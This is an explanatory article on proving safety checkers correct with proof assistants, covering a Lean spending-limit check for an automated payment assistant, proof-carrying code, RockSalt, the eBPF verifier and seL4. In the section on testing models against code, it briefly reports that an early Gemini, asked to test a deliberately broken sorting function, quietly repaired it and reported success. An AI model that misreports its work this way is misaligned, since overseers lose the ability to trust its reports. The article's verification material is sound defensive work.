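# Proving a safety checker correct with a proof assistant

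## What it means to prove a checker correct

A safety checker is a small program that limits what a component nobody fully trusts can do. It receives an action, a piece of code or a claimed result, compares it with a stated rule, and either accepts or rejects it. A browser can run one on machine code from an unknown website before executing it. A cloud service can run one each time a user asks for a file. Developers have also begun to use checkers on AI agents that send email or spend money.

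A bug in the checker can undo the protection it provides. Testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and an attacker looks for the others. A mathematical proof can cover every input. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks each step of such proofs, which people or AI systems write in full detail. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (named Coq until 2025), Isabelle/HOL and HOL4.

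### Finding a proof and checking it

A user of a proof assistant first states a theorem in a formal logic. The screen then shows the goal and the available assumptions. The user types commands called tactics, which turn the goal into simpler goals, until none remain. *Lean*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, compares this to a game in which the tactics are the moves. Some tactics take one small step, and others run long automated searches.

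Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs without endangering the result. According to the Rocq Prover manual, they only assemble a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a small core language. A separate part of the system, the kernel, then checks that this term proves the stated theorem. For example, to prove that 3 is odd, where "n is odd" means that some k satisfies n = 2k + 1, a proof has to supply the k. If the proof supplies k = 1, the kernel computes 2·1 + 1 = 3 and accepts it. The kernel would reject k = 2, whether that value came from a mathematician, a faulty tactic or a language model.

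Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. In Adam Chlipala's version, quoted in the Lean guide *What is the kernel?*, a reader of a proof can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the kernel alone. Another design, named LCF after an early prover, has the same aim. It keeps no proof term but allows only a few trusted functions to create an object of type "theorem", so every tactic has to go through them. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching prover, points out that neither design is automatically sound, since one wrong rule in the trusted part breaks either. Peano Lab's kernel is 234 lines long. Working proof assistants have larger kernels, and people have found faults in some of them.

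The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. For example, volunteers have submitted formally verified versions of leftpad, a small function that pads a string to a given width, to a public collection. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) reports that for one Hebrew letter with accents, the Lean version adds six dashes where a reader would expect nine. The proof is valid for the definition of length it uses, but that definition differs from the visible width that a person looking at a screen cares about.

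### Why a checker is the easier target

The kernel is itself a checker, and it can stay small because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding one. This applies well beyond proof assistants. Mehlhorn, in *Certifying Algorithms*, gives the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured black and white so that every link joins two different colours. An ordinary program prints yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also prints evidence for its answer, called a certificate. For "yes", the certificate is the colouring, which anyone can confirm by checking each link once. For "no", it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way.

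Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) noted in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that verifying the implementation of a complex algorithm was beyond the automatic tools of the time, but that the checker for its certificates was usually much simpler and within their reach. The proof has two parts. The first is a purely mathematical theorem, for instance that a graph with an odd loop cannot be two-coloured. The second is a theorem about the code, that the checker accepts exactly the genuine odd loops. Neither theorem depends on the program that found the loop, so its owner can rewrite that program without changing the proof.

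Proving a checker correct does not make the untrusted program correct. When that program produces a wrong answer, the checker rejects it and the user gets no answer. This is acceptable for many safety purposes, and especially attractive when the untrusted part is a learned component, usually a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and it contains no readable algorithm to compare with a specification.

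### A spending check

Suppose that a company lets an automated assistant pay invoices up to a limit. The checker takes the limit, the sum already spent and the amount of the new payment. In notation close to Lean's:

```lean
def allow (limit spent amount : Nat) : Bool :=
  decide (spent + amount ≤ limit)
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which has no largest value. `decide` turns a testable statement into true or false. If the limit is 100 and 60 is already spent, a request for 40 passes because the total would be 100, but a request for 70 fails because the total would be 130.

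The specification is the mathematical statement of what the checker must guarantee, here that spent plus amount stays within the limit. Soundness means that whatever the checker accepts satisfies the specification:

```lean
theorem allow_sound (limit spent amount : Nat)
    (h : allow limit spent amount = true) :
    spent + amount ≤ limit := by
  simpa [allow] using h
```

The theorem covers all limits, all past spending and all amounts. Its one assumption, `h`, is that the checker returned true, and its conclusion is that the sum is within the limit. The whole proof is the last line, which replaces `allow` in `h` with its definition. After that, `h` is the statement to be proved.

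A sceptic could object that this theorem barely does more than repeat the function, and for a single payment the objection is fair. The company, however, cares about the total after many payments. Let `run` process a list of requests, adding each accepted amount to `spent` and skipping each refused one:

```lean
def run (limit : Nat) : Nat → List Nat → Nat
  | spent, []             => spent
  | spent, amount :: rest =>
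      if allow limit spent amount
      then run limit (spent + amount) rest
      else run limit spent rest

theorem run_within (limit : Nat) (requests : List Nat) :
    ∀ spent, spent ≤ limit → run limit spent requests ≤ limit
```

The proof goes by induction on the list of requests. If the list is empty, the total is the starting value, which is within the limit by assumption. Otherwise, the checker either refuses or accepts the first request. If it refuses, the total doesn't change. If it accepts, the new total is still within the limit by `allow_sound`. In both cases the rest of the list starts from a permitted total, so the same argument applies to it. Therefore no sequence of requests can take the total above the limit, whatever its length and even if it was chosen to defeat the checker. Most proofs about real checkers are far longer but have the same structure, with a fact about one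 step and an induction that extends it to a whole run.

### What the theorem leaves open

Computers usually add numbers of a fixed size. A 32-bit unsigned integer has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and addition on this type wraps around to zero when it passes the largest one, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Fixed-Precision Integers*. The C standard requires the same for unsigned integers, but if a signed integer overflows, the program may do anything, according to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*. Suppose the production checker uses 32-bit unsigned integers, the limit is 100 and the assistant has spent 10. If the assistant then asks to pay 4,294,967,290, the true sum is 4,294,967,300, but the machine computes 4. The checker approves the payment because 4 is less than 100.

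Moving the proof to 32-bit numbers does not automatically expose the fault. Put Lean's 32-bit type in place of `Nat` throughout `allow_sound` and the theorem remains provable, because the plus sign in the specification now wraps too. For this payment it comes down to 4 ≤ 100, which is true. The specification has to convert the inputs to unlimited numbers before adding them:

```lean
spent.toNat + amount.toNat ≤ limit.toNat
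```

With that conclusion no proof exists, and somebody who tries to write one will get stuck at the overflow. A corrected function avoids the addition:

```lean
def allow32 (limit spent amount : UInt32) : Bool :=
  decide (spent ≤ limit) && decide (amount ≤ limit - spent)
```

The comparison of `spent` with `limit` has to be there. Without it the subtraction could wrap below zero and produce an enormous allowance.

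Even a professional's correctness proof can miss a bug if it treats a computer's integers as unlimited. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes such a bug in binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct in a well-known textbook, and Bloch had written one for Java's standard library. Both computed a midpoint by adding two positions, and the sum could overflow once the list had about a billion entries. The Java version was in use for about nine years before the bug broke somebody's program. Bentley's proof was informal and on paper, but a proof assistant would have accepted the same reasoning about unlimited integers.

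A sound checker can still be useless. A function that returns false for every payment satisfies `allow_sound`, because the theorem concerns only accepted payments and there are none. That function lacks completeness, which means accepting everything that satisfies the specification. For the spending check, completeness is the converse of `allow_sound`: if spent plus amount is within the limit, then `allow` returns true. Both directions hold here. For harder rules, full completeness is often out of reach, and designers settle for a sound checker that rejects some harmless requests. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, ranks its entrants as one would want for safety, first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid proofs they reject.

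The theorem also assumes that `spent` is correct. If the ledger omits yesterday's payments, the checker can approve payments today that exceed the limit, and the theorem still holds. Simultaneous requests can cause the same problem. If the limit is 100, 60 has been spent, and two requests for 40 arrive at once, two copies of the checker may both read 60 before either payment reaches the ledger. Both then approve, and the total comes to 140. The theorem about `run` rules this out only because `run` handles requests one at a time and keeps its own count. Computer Things describes wrong assumptions of this sort as arguably the most important and most subtle source of bugs in verified code, and notes that an assumption can also become false long after deployment.

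Finally, the assistant may have another way to pay. If it also holds the number of a company credit card, it can pay without calling the proved function. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the condition that every relevant action passes through the checker. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* takes the term from a classic list of design rules, which requires a system to check every access to every object. A US government catalogue of security controls, quoted in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. A proof assistant helps greatly with the analysis, but showing that the rest of the system always calls the checker takes a separate argument.

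### From the theorem to the running system

Several layers lie between a theorem about the checker and a payment that a bank executes. The theorem's guarantee applies to the payment only if every layer is correct.

| Layer | What has to be true | A failure in the spending check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem states the rule that people meant | The company wanted a daily limit and the theorem describes a lifetime one |
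| Source code | The proof is about the code that the team ships | A developer edits the shipped copy after the proof |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves as the source does | An optimisation removes a comparison |
| Runtime | Libraries and built-in routines match their mathematical models | A fast addition routine wraps where the model does not |
| Operating system | It runs the program unaltered and isolates its memory | Another process overwrites the limit |
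| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as documented | A flipped bit turns a refusal into an approval |
| Inputs | The values describe the world truthfully | The ledger omits a payment |

The trusted code base, often called the trusted computing base, is all the unverified code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) also includes the specification and every definition that the theorem's statement uses, because a wrong definition yields a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Definitions used only inside the proof don't need to be trusted, since the kernel checks them.

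The size of the trusted code base depends on what the reader wants to believe. The guide page *Trust* explains what this includes for Lean, using a list by the Lean developer Mario Carneiro. To believe a theorem about `allow`, a reader has to trust Lean's logic, a program that implements the kernel, and the machine it ran on. To believe that the compiled program obeys the theorem, the reader must also trust Lean's compiler, which produces C code, and the C compiler that turns this code into an executable. The reader must also trust the native routines that Lean substitutes for some definitions to make programs faster. For example, the compiled program uses a native routine for 32-bit addition in place of the mathematical definition used in the proof, and no proof shows that the two agree.

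### Three ways to link the proof to the program

The most direct approach is to prove the running code itself correct. The proof assistant then needs a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each construct in the programming language does, to reason about the program as written. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes checkers written in C that its researchers translated into Isabelle/HOL with a tool from the seL4 project, which had verified an operating-system kernel. They proved checkers correct for three graph problems, including whether a network can be drawn without crossing links. One of the researchers spent several months learning to use the tools at the Australian institute that developed them, and the hardest checker also depended on a colleague's parallel formalisation of basic graph theory.

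Proofs about real code often take the form of a refinement proof, which shows that a concrete program does only what a more abstract description of it allows. The spending check gives a miniature one, with `allow` as the description and `allow32` as the program:

```lean
theorem allow32_refines (limit spent amount : UInt32)
    (h : allow32 limit spent amount = true) :
    allow limit.toNat spent.toNat amount.toNat = true
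```

Whenever the 32-bit program accepts a payment, the ideal function accepts it too. Because `spent` is at most `limit`, the subtraction does not wrap, so `amount` is at most the true difference. Adding `spent` to both sides gives the required inequality. Everything already proved about payments that `allow` accepts therefore also holds for payments that `allow32` accepts. The same theorem cannot be proved for the faulty version that adds first.

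It takes less work to prove a model of the checker correct and test the production code against it. Engineers write and prove a clean version of the checker in the proof assistant, and keep the production program in whatever language the company uses. They then run both on the same inputs and look for differences in their outputs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* mentions an example for GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a peer-to-peer network. The production code is in Go and the model is in the prover ACL2s, and the team compared them using hand-written and randomly generated tests.

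With this approach, the link between the model and the code is only as good as the tests. For example, with a limit of 100 and 10 already spent, the spending check that overflows wrongly approves exactly ten of the 4,294,967,296 possible amounts. A million amounts drawn evenly at random would include one of those ten about once in 430 attempts. A tester who tries the largest possible amount finds the fault at once, so much depends on how people choose the inputs. The model may also differ from the code in ways that make the code look better than it is. The same essay reports that an early version of Google's Gemini, given a deliberately broken sorting function and asked for a test, quietly repaired the function, tested the repaired version and reported success.

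The remaining approach is to write the checker in the proof assistant's own language, prove it correct there, and let a compiler translate it into an executable. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) did this for a result about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. The original computation required an enormous search. The researchers first had it log its successful steps, and a separate Java program confirmed the log in just over six hours. Because the Java program had not itself been proved correct, they then wrote a checker in Coq, proved it sound, and used Coq's extraction feature to turn it into a runnable program. The log remained untrusted, but a wrong entry could not produce a false result.

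Here the guarantee depends on the translator. If nobody has proved the translator correct, it joins the trusted code base, as Lean's compiler does. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source does; CompCert, a C compiler proved in Rocq, is the best-known example. Someone still has to decide where to stop proving, because the compiler's theorem relies on a description of the processor that can be wrong. RowHammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, exploits behaviour that ordinary descriptions of a chip leave out. One can extend the specification to cover more of the machine, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* observes, but the statement then grows so long that it becomes hard to review, perhaps as hard as the code.

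## A small checker for untrusted machine code: proof-carrying code and RockSalt

Machine code is the sequence of bytes that a processor executes directly. It runs fast, but it can overwrite any memory the processor lets it reach. An operating system or browser that runs untrusted machine code inside its own memory must first check that the code will stay within its limits.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

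In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code. The host publishes a safety policy, and the code's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The host checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed, because it needs no run-time checks.

One of their examples is an operating-system kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and a data word. A process may install code in the kernel that reads its own entry, but this code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the code starts, register r0 contains the address of the tag, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. This program obeys the policy:

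```text
      load r1 from address r0        (the tag)
      if r1 = 0, go to end
      store r2 at address r0 + 8     (the data word)
end:  return
```

The host works out what the proof must show by going backwards through the program. Returning requires nothing. The store requires r0 + 8 to be writable, but because of the branch this matters only if r1 is not zero. The load puts the tag in r1 and requires r0 to be readable. For the whole program, the condition is:

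```text
readable(r0)  and  (if tag ≠ 0 then writable(r0 + 8))
```

The policy grants both parts, so the proof is short. Without the branch, the program would need r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is, and no proof of that exists. The supplier can't substitute a proof of something easier, because the host computes the condition from the code it received. An attacker might alter the code and the proof together so that they still pass, but Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the altered program would still be safe.

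Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made with three existing methods. They generated these proofs automatically, but the filters had no loops, and Necula and Lee considered generating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

The host still has to trust its policy and its proof checker. Appel and colleagues got these down to 2,668 lines for programs on the Sparc processor. Java virtual machines, which also run foreign code, had between 50,000 and 200,000 trusted lines at the time.

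| Part of the trusted code base | Lines |
|---|---|
| What each Sparc instruction does | 1,005 |
| How bytes encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Definition of a safe program | 105 |
| C code that reads the definitions above | 428 |
| C code that checks proofs | 167 |
| Remaining C code | 208 |

More than half of the total describes the processor. Appel and colleagues did not prove the C program correct. They argued that any such proof would depend on a proof assistant with a larger trusted code base than their checker, so they made the program short enough for people to inspect. It compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a patient reader to compare with the C source.

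### Native Client and the trouble with x86

Google's Native Client allowed the Chrome browser to run machine code from websites. A checker examined the bytes and accepted or rejected them, without requiring a proof from the supplier. Under its sandbox rule, a program could read and write only its own data, execute only its own code, and contact the browser only through fixed entry points. It could not make system calls, which are direct requests to the operating system. A contest run by Google showed that early versions of the checker had bugs that attackers could exploit. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues described a replacement whose core they proved correct in Coq.

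On the 32-bit x86 processors that RockSalt covers, special registers define the segments of memory that a program may use, and the processor blocks access outside them. So the checker mainly has to ensure that the program never changes or overrides these registers.

A checker must do more than read x86 instructions one by one from the beginning, because they vary in length and the meaning of the bytes depends on where the processor starts reading. The instruction `05 CD 80 00 00`, written in hexadecimal, adds 32,973 to a register called EAX. A processor that starts at the second byte instead reads `CD 80`, which is a system call on Linux. A checker that reads only from the first byte would miss this forbidden call in a program that jumps to the second.

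McCamant and Morrisett report in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original sandboxing technique worked only on processors with simpler instruction sets. Native Client adopted their solution for x86. Its compiler arranges the code so that an instruction starts at every 32nd byte. Before any jump to an address held in a register, the compiler inserts a mask, an instruction that rounds the address down to a multiple of 32. McCamant and Morrisett had proved that seven kinds of instruction respected their rule, but they had not proved their checker correct. Two other researchers later found several bugs in the part of the checker that decodes instructions.

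### Checking a masked jump

RockSalt compares the bytes with three patterns: a masked jump, an ordinary instruction that always continues to the next one, and a direct jump, whose destination is written in the instruction. Consider this 32-byte program:

| Position | Bytes | Effect | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `05 CD 80 00 00` | Add 32,973 to EAX | Ordinary |
| 5 | `83 E1 E0 FF E1` | Round ECX down to a multiple of 32, then jump to that address | Masked jump |
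| 10 to 31 | `90`, 22 times | Do nothing | Ordinary |

The checker marks position 0 as a permitted destination, matches the addition and moves forward five bytes. It then marks position 5 and matches the mask and the jump together, so it never marks position 8, where the jump begins. It goes on to mark each of the remaining positions. Finally, it confirms that every multiple of 32 within the program is marked and that every direct jump leads to a marked position, so the program passes.

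Suppose an attacker puts 1 into ECX, hoping to reach the hidden system call. The mask turns 1 into 0, and the jump lands at the start of the addition. If ECX contains a large number, the masked address lies outside the program and the processor's segment limit stops the jump. The attacker might also replace some of the idle bytes with a direct jump to position 8 to skip the mask. The checker rejects this because position 8 has no mark. It also rejects a register jump with no mask before it, because none of the three patterns matches.

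The checker has to try to match a masked jump before an ordinary instruction, because a mask on its own is a legal ordinary instruction.

### From a grammar to tables, and from tables to a theorem

Google's checker was about 600 statements of handwritten C that mixed decoding with policy enforcement. Morrisett and colleagues instead wrote each pattern as a grammar, which describes the permitted sequences of bits and closely follows the tables in Intel's manual. A program in Coq turns each grammar into a lookup table.

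It does this by repeatedly computing what may still follow a given byte. For example, a masked jump starts with `83`. If the next byte is `E1`, the register is ECX, and the rest must be `E0` followed by a jump or call through ECX. Each distinct remainder becomes a state, and the table gives the next state for every state and byte. The largest table has only 61 states. The checker that uses the tables is about 80 lines of Coq.

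The researchers proved that the generated tables recognise the patterns, and that any bytes the patterns match decode to the expected kind of instruction in their processor model. They also proved that no sequence of bytes decodes to two different instructions. Their first attempt at that proof failed because they had flipped one bit while copying a rare form of the MOV instruction.

The main theorem is that an accepted program, started properly, stays in the sandbox. The proof is an induction like the one for the spending check. A state is safe if the segment registers and the program's code are unchanged and the next instruction is at a marked position. An ordinary instruction or a direct jump leads from one safe state to another. After a mask, the next instruction is a jump at an unmarked position, so the proof has to cover one more step. The jump lands on a multiple of 32, which the checker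 has already confirmed is marked.

The definitions came to about 5,000 lines of Coq, including comments, and the proofs to another 10,000.

### Testing the model of the processor

The theorem is about a model of the x86 that decodes over 130 instructions and defines the effects of more than 70. Morrisett and colleagues were certain that a model this complicated would contain bugs, so they made it executable and compared it with a real processor, using an Intel tool that records the registers after every instruction.

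For some tests, the team used randomly generated C programs and compared over 10 million executed instructions in about 60 hours. But compilers avoid many legal instructions and encodings, and these tests missed the MOV error that the failed proof exposed. The team also used the grammar to generate random instructions, including forms that compilers rarely produce (the add-with-carry instruction alone has fourteen forms).

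The model leaves out interrupts, page tables and programs that run several threads at once.

### Speed, and what remained trusted

Google's checker took 0.90 seconds to check a program compiled from about 200,000 lines of C, and RockSalt took 0.24, though there was no measurable difference on small programs. Google's code also handled floating-point instructions, which RockSalt didn't support, so comparing their sizes is somewhat unfair to Google's checker. An earlier verified approach, for ARM processors, took about 2.5 hours on a program of 300 instructions because it constructed a proof for each program. RockSalt's proof is done in advance and covers all programs, so the browser only has to look up bytes in tables.

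The theorem covers the 80 lines of Coq, but the code that ran was a C translation of just under 100 lines. The team translated it by hand to avoid bringing another language's compiler and runtime into the browser. They tested the C version against Google's checker on more than two thousand generated programs, and the two always agreed, though both could still share a mistake. A proof about the binary, like the one for the seL4 kernel, would have covered the code that ran.

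The loader also stayed in the trusted code base. The theorem assumes that the loader puts code and data in separate segments, sets the segment registers correctly, starts the program at a marked position, and loads the same bytes that the checker examined.

### The eBPF verifier, which grew without such a proof

The eBPF verifier in Linux does a similar job. Users can load small programs, written in a simple instruction set called eBPF, into the kernel to process network traffic or monitor the system. The verifier must establish that each program uses memory safely and terminates. If it accepts a program, the kernel translates it to machine code and runs it with access to sensitive kernel data.

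The verifier's task is much larger than RockSalt's. It follows every path through a program and tracks which values each register could contain, using intervals and a record of which bits are known. This loses information. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes n bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes at most 800 − n more. The total can't exceed 800, but the verifier treats n and 800 − n as unrelated numbers between 0 and 800, calculates a maximum total of 1,600, and rejects the program.

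Developers encounter such rejections in practice. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) reproduced 235 of them. In 44 cases the source code was correct, and 12 of those led to repairs in the verifier. Accepting an unsafe program is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, cite several studies in which errors in tracking values could make the verifier accept unsafe programs. But the largest share of the vulnerabilities they collected was in the runtime code that eBPF programs use after acceptance, so even a perfect verifier would leave many of them in place.

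Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier correct, including some of its arithmetic on partly known numbers, in which each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. According to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), earlier proofs for addition and subtraction had been checked by machine only for numbers of limited width, and the general case had been proved on paper. Linux adopted the paper's own multiplication routine in version 6.18. Results like these cover individual operations, and most of the verifier remains unproved.

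Proof-carrying code has also been revived as a way to accept safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition, it produces a formula describing the violation, and an automatic solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can never be true. If the solver finds one, a checker inside the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps.

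That checker was about 5,000 lines of unproved C. While formalising it, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. The checker applied some invalid rules of arithmetic, accepted some steps without checking them, and sometimes accessed memory out of bounds. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. Their replacement, Keel, is about 6,600 lines of C, proved in Lean to accept only valid proofs, use memory safely, and run in time proportional to the size of its input. It was also 1.3 times faster overall. The eBPF verifier remains in the trusted code base, however, because it still produces the formula.

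### Why RockSalt was feasible

RockSalt was feasible largely because the segment hardware already confined memory access, so the checker never had to work out which address an instruction would use. The eBPF verifier has no such hardware protection and must reason about register values, which determine whether a store is safe.

Native Client's compiler also made checking easier by putting every mask directly before its jump, so a table could recognise the pair from a few adjacent bytes. The checker could reject every other arrangement with little inconvenience, since suppliers could recompile their programs. Finally, the proof's one large assumption was that its model of the processor was accurate, and the team could test this by comparing the model with a real processor millions of times. Such testing is seldom possible when a safety rule depends on people's intentions or on the outside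 world.

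## The seL4 kernel: what a proof down to machine code costs

RockSalt's theorem covered a Coq program, but the code that ran was a hand-written C translation of it. The seL4 team proved the kernel's C code itself correct in Isabelle/HOL and later extended the proof to the compiled machine code.

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where any bug can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves file systems, networking and most device drivers to ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

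### A kernel as a checker

Programs on one machine share its memory. The kernel keeps them apart by deciding which memory each program may use and recording this in page tables. The processor checks every memory access by a program against these tables and blocks any that they don't permit.

A program can change a table, or perform other operations such as stopping another program's thread, only by making a request to the kernel. The request must refer to a capability, a token that names an object and the rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities itself and rejects any request that lacks a suitable one.

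The hard part is reusing memory. Suppose a program gives up a page of memory and the kernel turns it into another program's page table. If an old capability to that page survived, its holder could rewrite the table and access anything. Searching the whole system for leftover capabilities would be slow, so the kernel records which capability came from which and compares a few neighbouring entries. This shortcut is safe only if the record is complete and in the right order after every operation. The team proved about 80 such invariants, which are facts that must always hold.

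### From the specification to the machine code

*seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2010) describes the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification, which the team imported from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, defines how each operation works. The C code implements the kernel that runs.

The levels differ, for example, in how they choose the next thread to run. The abstract specification allows any ready thread or an idle thread. The executable specification searches queues in order of priority, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

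A refinement proof connects each level to the one above. Let s be a state of the lower level, σ a state of the upper level, and R the relation that says when the two match. The team had to prove, for every possible step:

```text
if R(σ, s) and the lower level can step from s to s′,
then the upper level can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)
```

If the C code picks thread 7 and thread 7 is ready, the abstract specification also allows that choice, so the condition holds. If the code could pick a blocked thread, no abstract step would match and the proof would fail. By induction, every run of the C code corresponds to a run that the abstract specification allows. In the model, user programs can change the memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

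In the last step of the proof, automatic tools compare the compiled machine code with the C code as Isabelle/HOL models it. They repeat this for each binary, so nobody has to prove the compiler correct. Two of these tools, the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, provide less assurance than Isabelle/HOL.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The researchers therefore proved security theorems about the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the code.

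A policy lists what each component may do to the others. The integrity theorem establishes that no component can modify data unless the policy allows it. For example, if component A may only send messages to component B, then A can change only itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's thread. A companion theorem establishes that no component ever gains more authority than the policy allows.

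Confidentiality means that one component can't learn about another without permission, and refinement alone does not preserve it. Suppose the specification allows either of two threads to run next. Code that chose between them according to a secret bit would still obey the specification, but anyone who saw which thread ran would learn the bit. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had to modify the kernel before they could prove confidentiality for its 8,830 lines of C (*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, 2013).

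### Twenty person-years

The first complete proof, finished in 2009, covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took about 2.5 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into proving the kernel itself.

Connecting the abstract and executable specifications took almost three times as much work as connecting the executable specification to the C code. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage, which led to about 500 changes to the two specifications. About half of those changes related to bugs, such as missing checks on user input. By the end of the second stage, the project had found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of them through testing, early use and static analysis. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened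 a security hole.

The team estimated that the verification cost about $700 per line of code. This can be compared with high-level certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, which requires proofs about the design but only testing and inspection to connect the design to the code. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) concluded that their proof had been cheaper than full high-assurance certification, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering of embedded software. The 2010 paper predicted that a similar new kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof. These comparisons were made by the people who did the work, and they concern proofs written by hand, before AI systems could write long ones.

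### Changing proved code

Every change to the kernel may require a change to the proof. The team reported three examples:

| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of capability for replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

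Adding the reply capability took a lot of proof work because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Local optimisations that didn't change the kernel's visible behaviour were always easy to re-verify. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). Heiser thinks that only software as widely reusable as this kernel can justify the effort.

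### The size of a statement and the size of its proof

A project manager would like to know how much work a proof will take before starting. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which large proofs are built, from seL4 and two other large software verifications. The proofs of these lemmas had about 215,000 lines in total. The researchers found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the number of different definitions its statement depends on. If one statement depends on twice as many definitions as another, its proof tends to be four times as long.

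Other studies of the seL4 kernel found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that code size grows in proportion to the length of the specification. Klein and colleagues combined these results into a tentative rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which would heavily favour small checkers. In theory, splitting a system into ten independent modules would cut the work to a tenth, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too much to be separated this way.

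The rule has limited value for forecasting. The constant varied widely between projects, so knowing it for one doesn't predict the effort another will take. In most projects, the correlation was also much weaker unless the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Nobody can be certain which definitions those are until the proof exists, though Klein and colleagues argue that an expert could make a good guess. A later study of about 200 Isabelle proof collections found that the rule fit only about 50 of them well, with software verification strongly represented among those.

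### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that still have to hold:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors are correct. The kernel uses them mainly when a program enters or leaves it.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, and the code that manages its caches does not affect the kernel's behaviour.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in the right state.
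- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team proved conditions meant to ensure this, but no proof shows that the list of conditions is complete.
- Devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The team knows this to be false.

The assumption about devices leaves a gap in complete mediation, because a device such as a network card can copy data straight into memory without going through the page tables. Many machines have a separate unit that restricts which memory devices can access, but none of the verified configurations covers it. The driver of such a device must therefore be proved correct too, even though it runs as an ordinary program.

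Timing is the best-known channel that the proofs do not cover. Two programs that share a processor's cache can affect each other's speed, so one may infer what the other is doing by timing its own operations. Researchers are extending the proofs to cover this, but Sison (2026) notes that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instructions for clearing some of the state that programs share, so some timing channels could not be closed.

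The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Since then, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16.0.0, published in July 2026, describe a more serious defect. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could unmap a page table and then request a cache operation on a page that had depended on it. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, and crashed. Every earlier version had this fault, including the verified configurations, because the proof had assumed that cache operations were harmless.

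### What the proofs cover in 2026

Each proof applies to a particular processor, board and set of build options. The table combines information from seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the release notes for version 16.0.0, and two announcements, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* (64-bit Arm) and *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021).

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code |
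|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, able to host virtual machines | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
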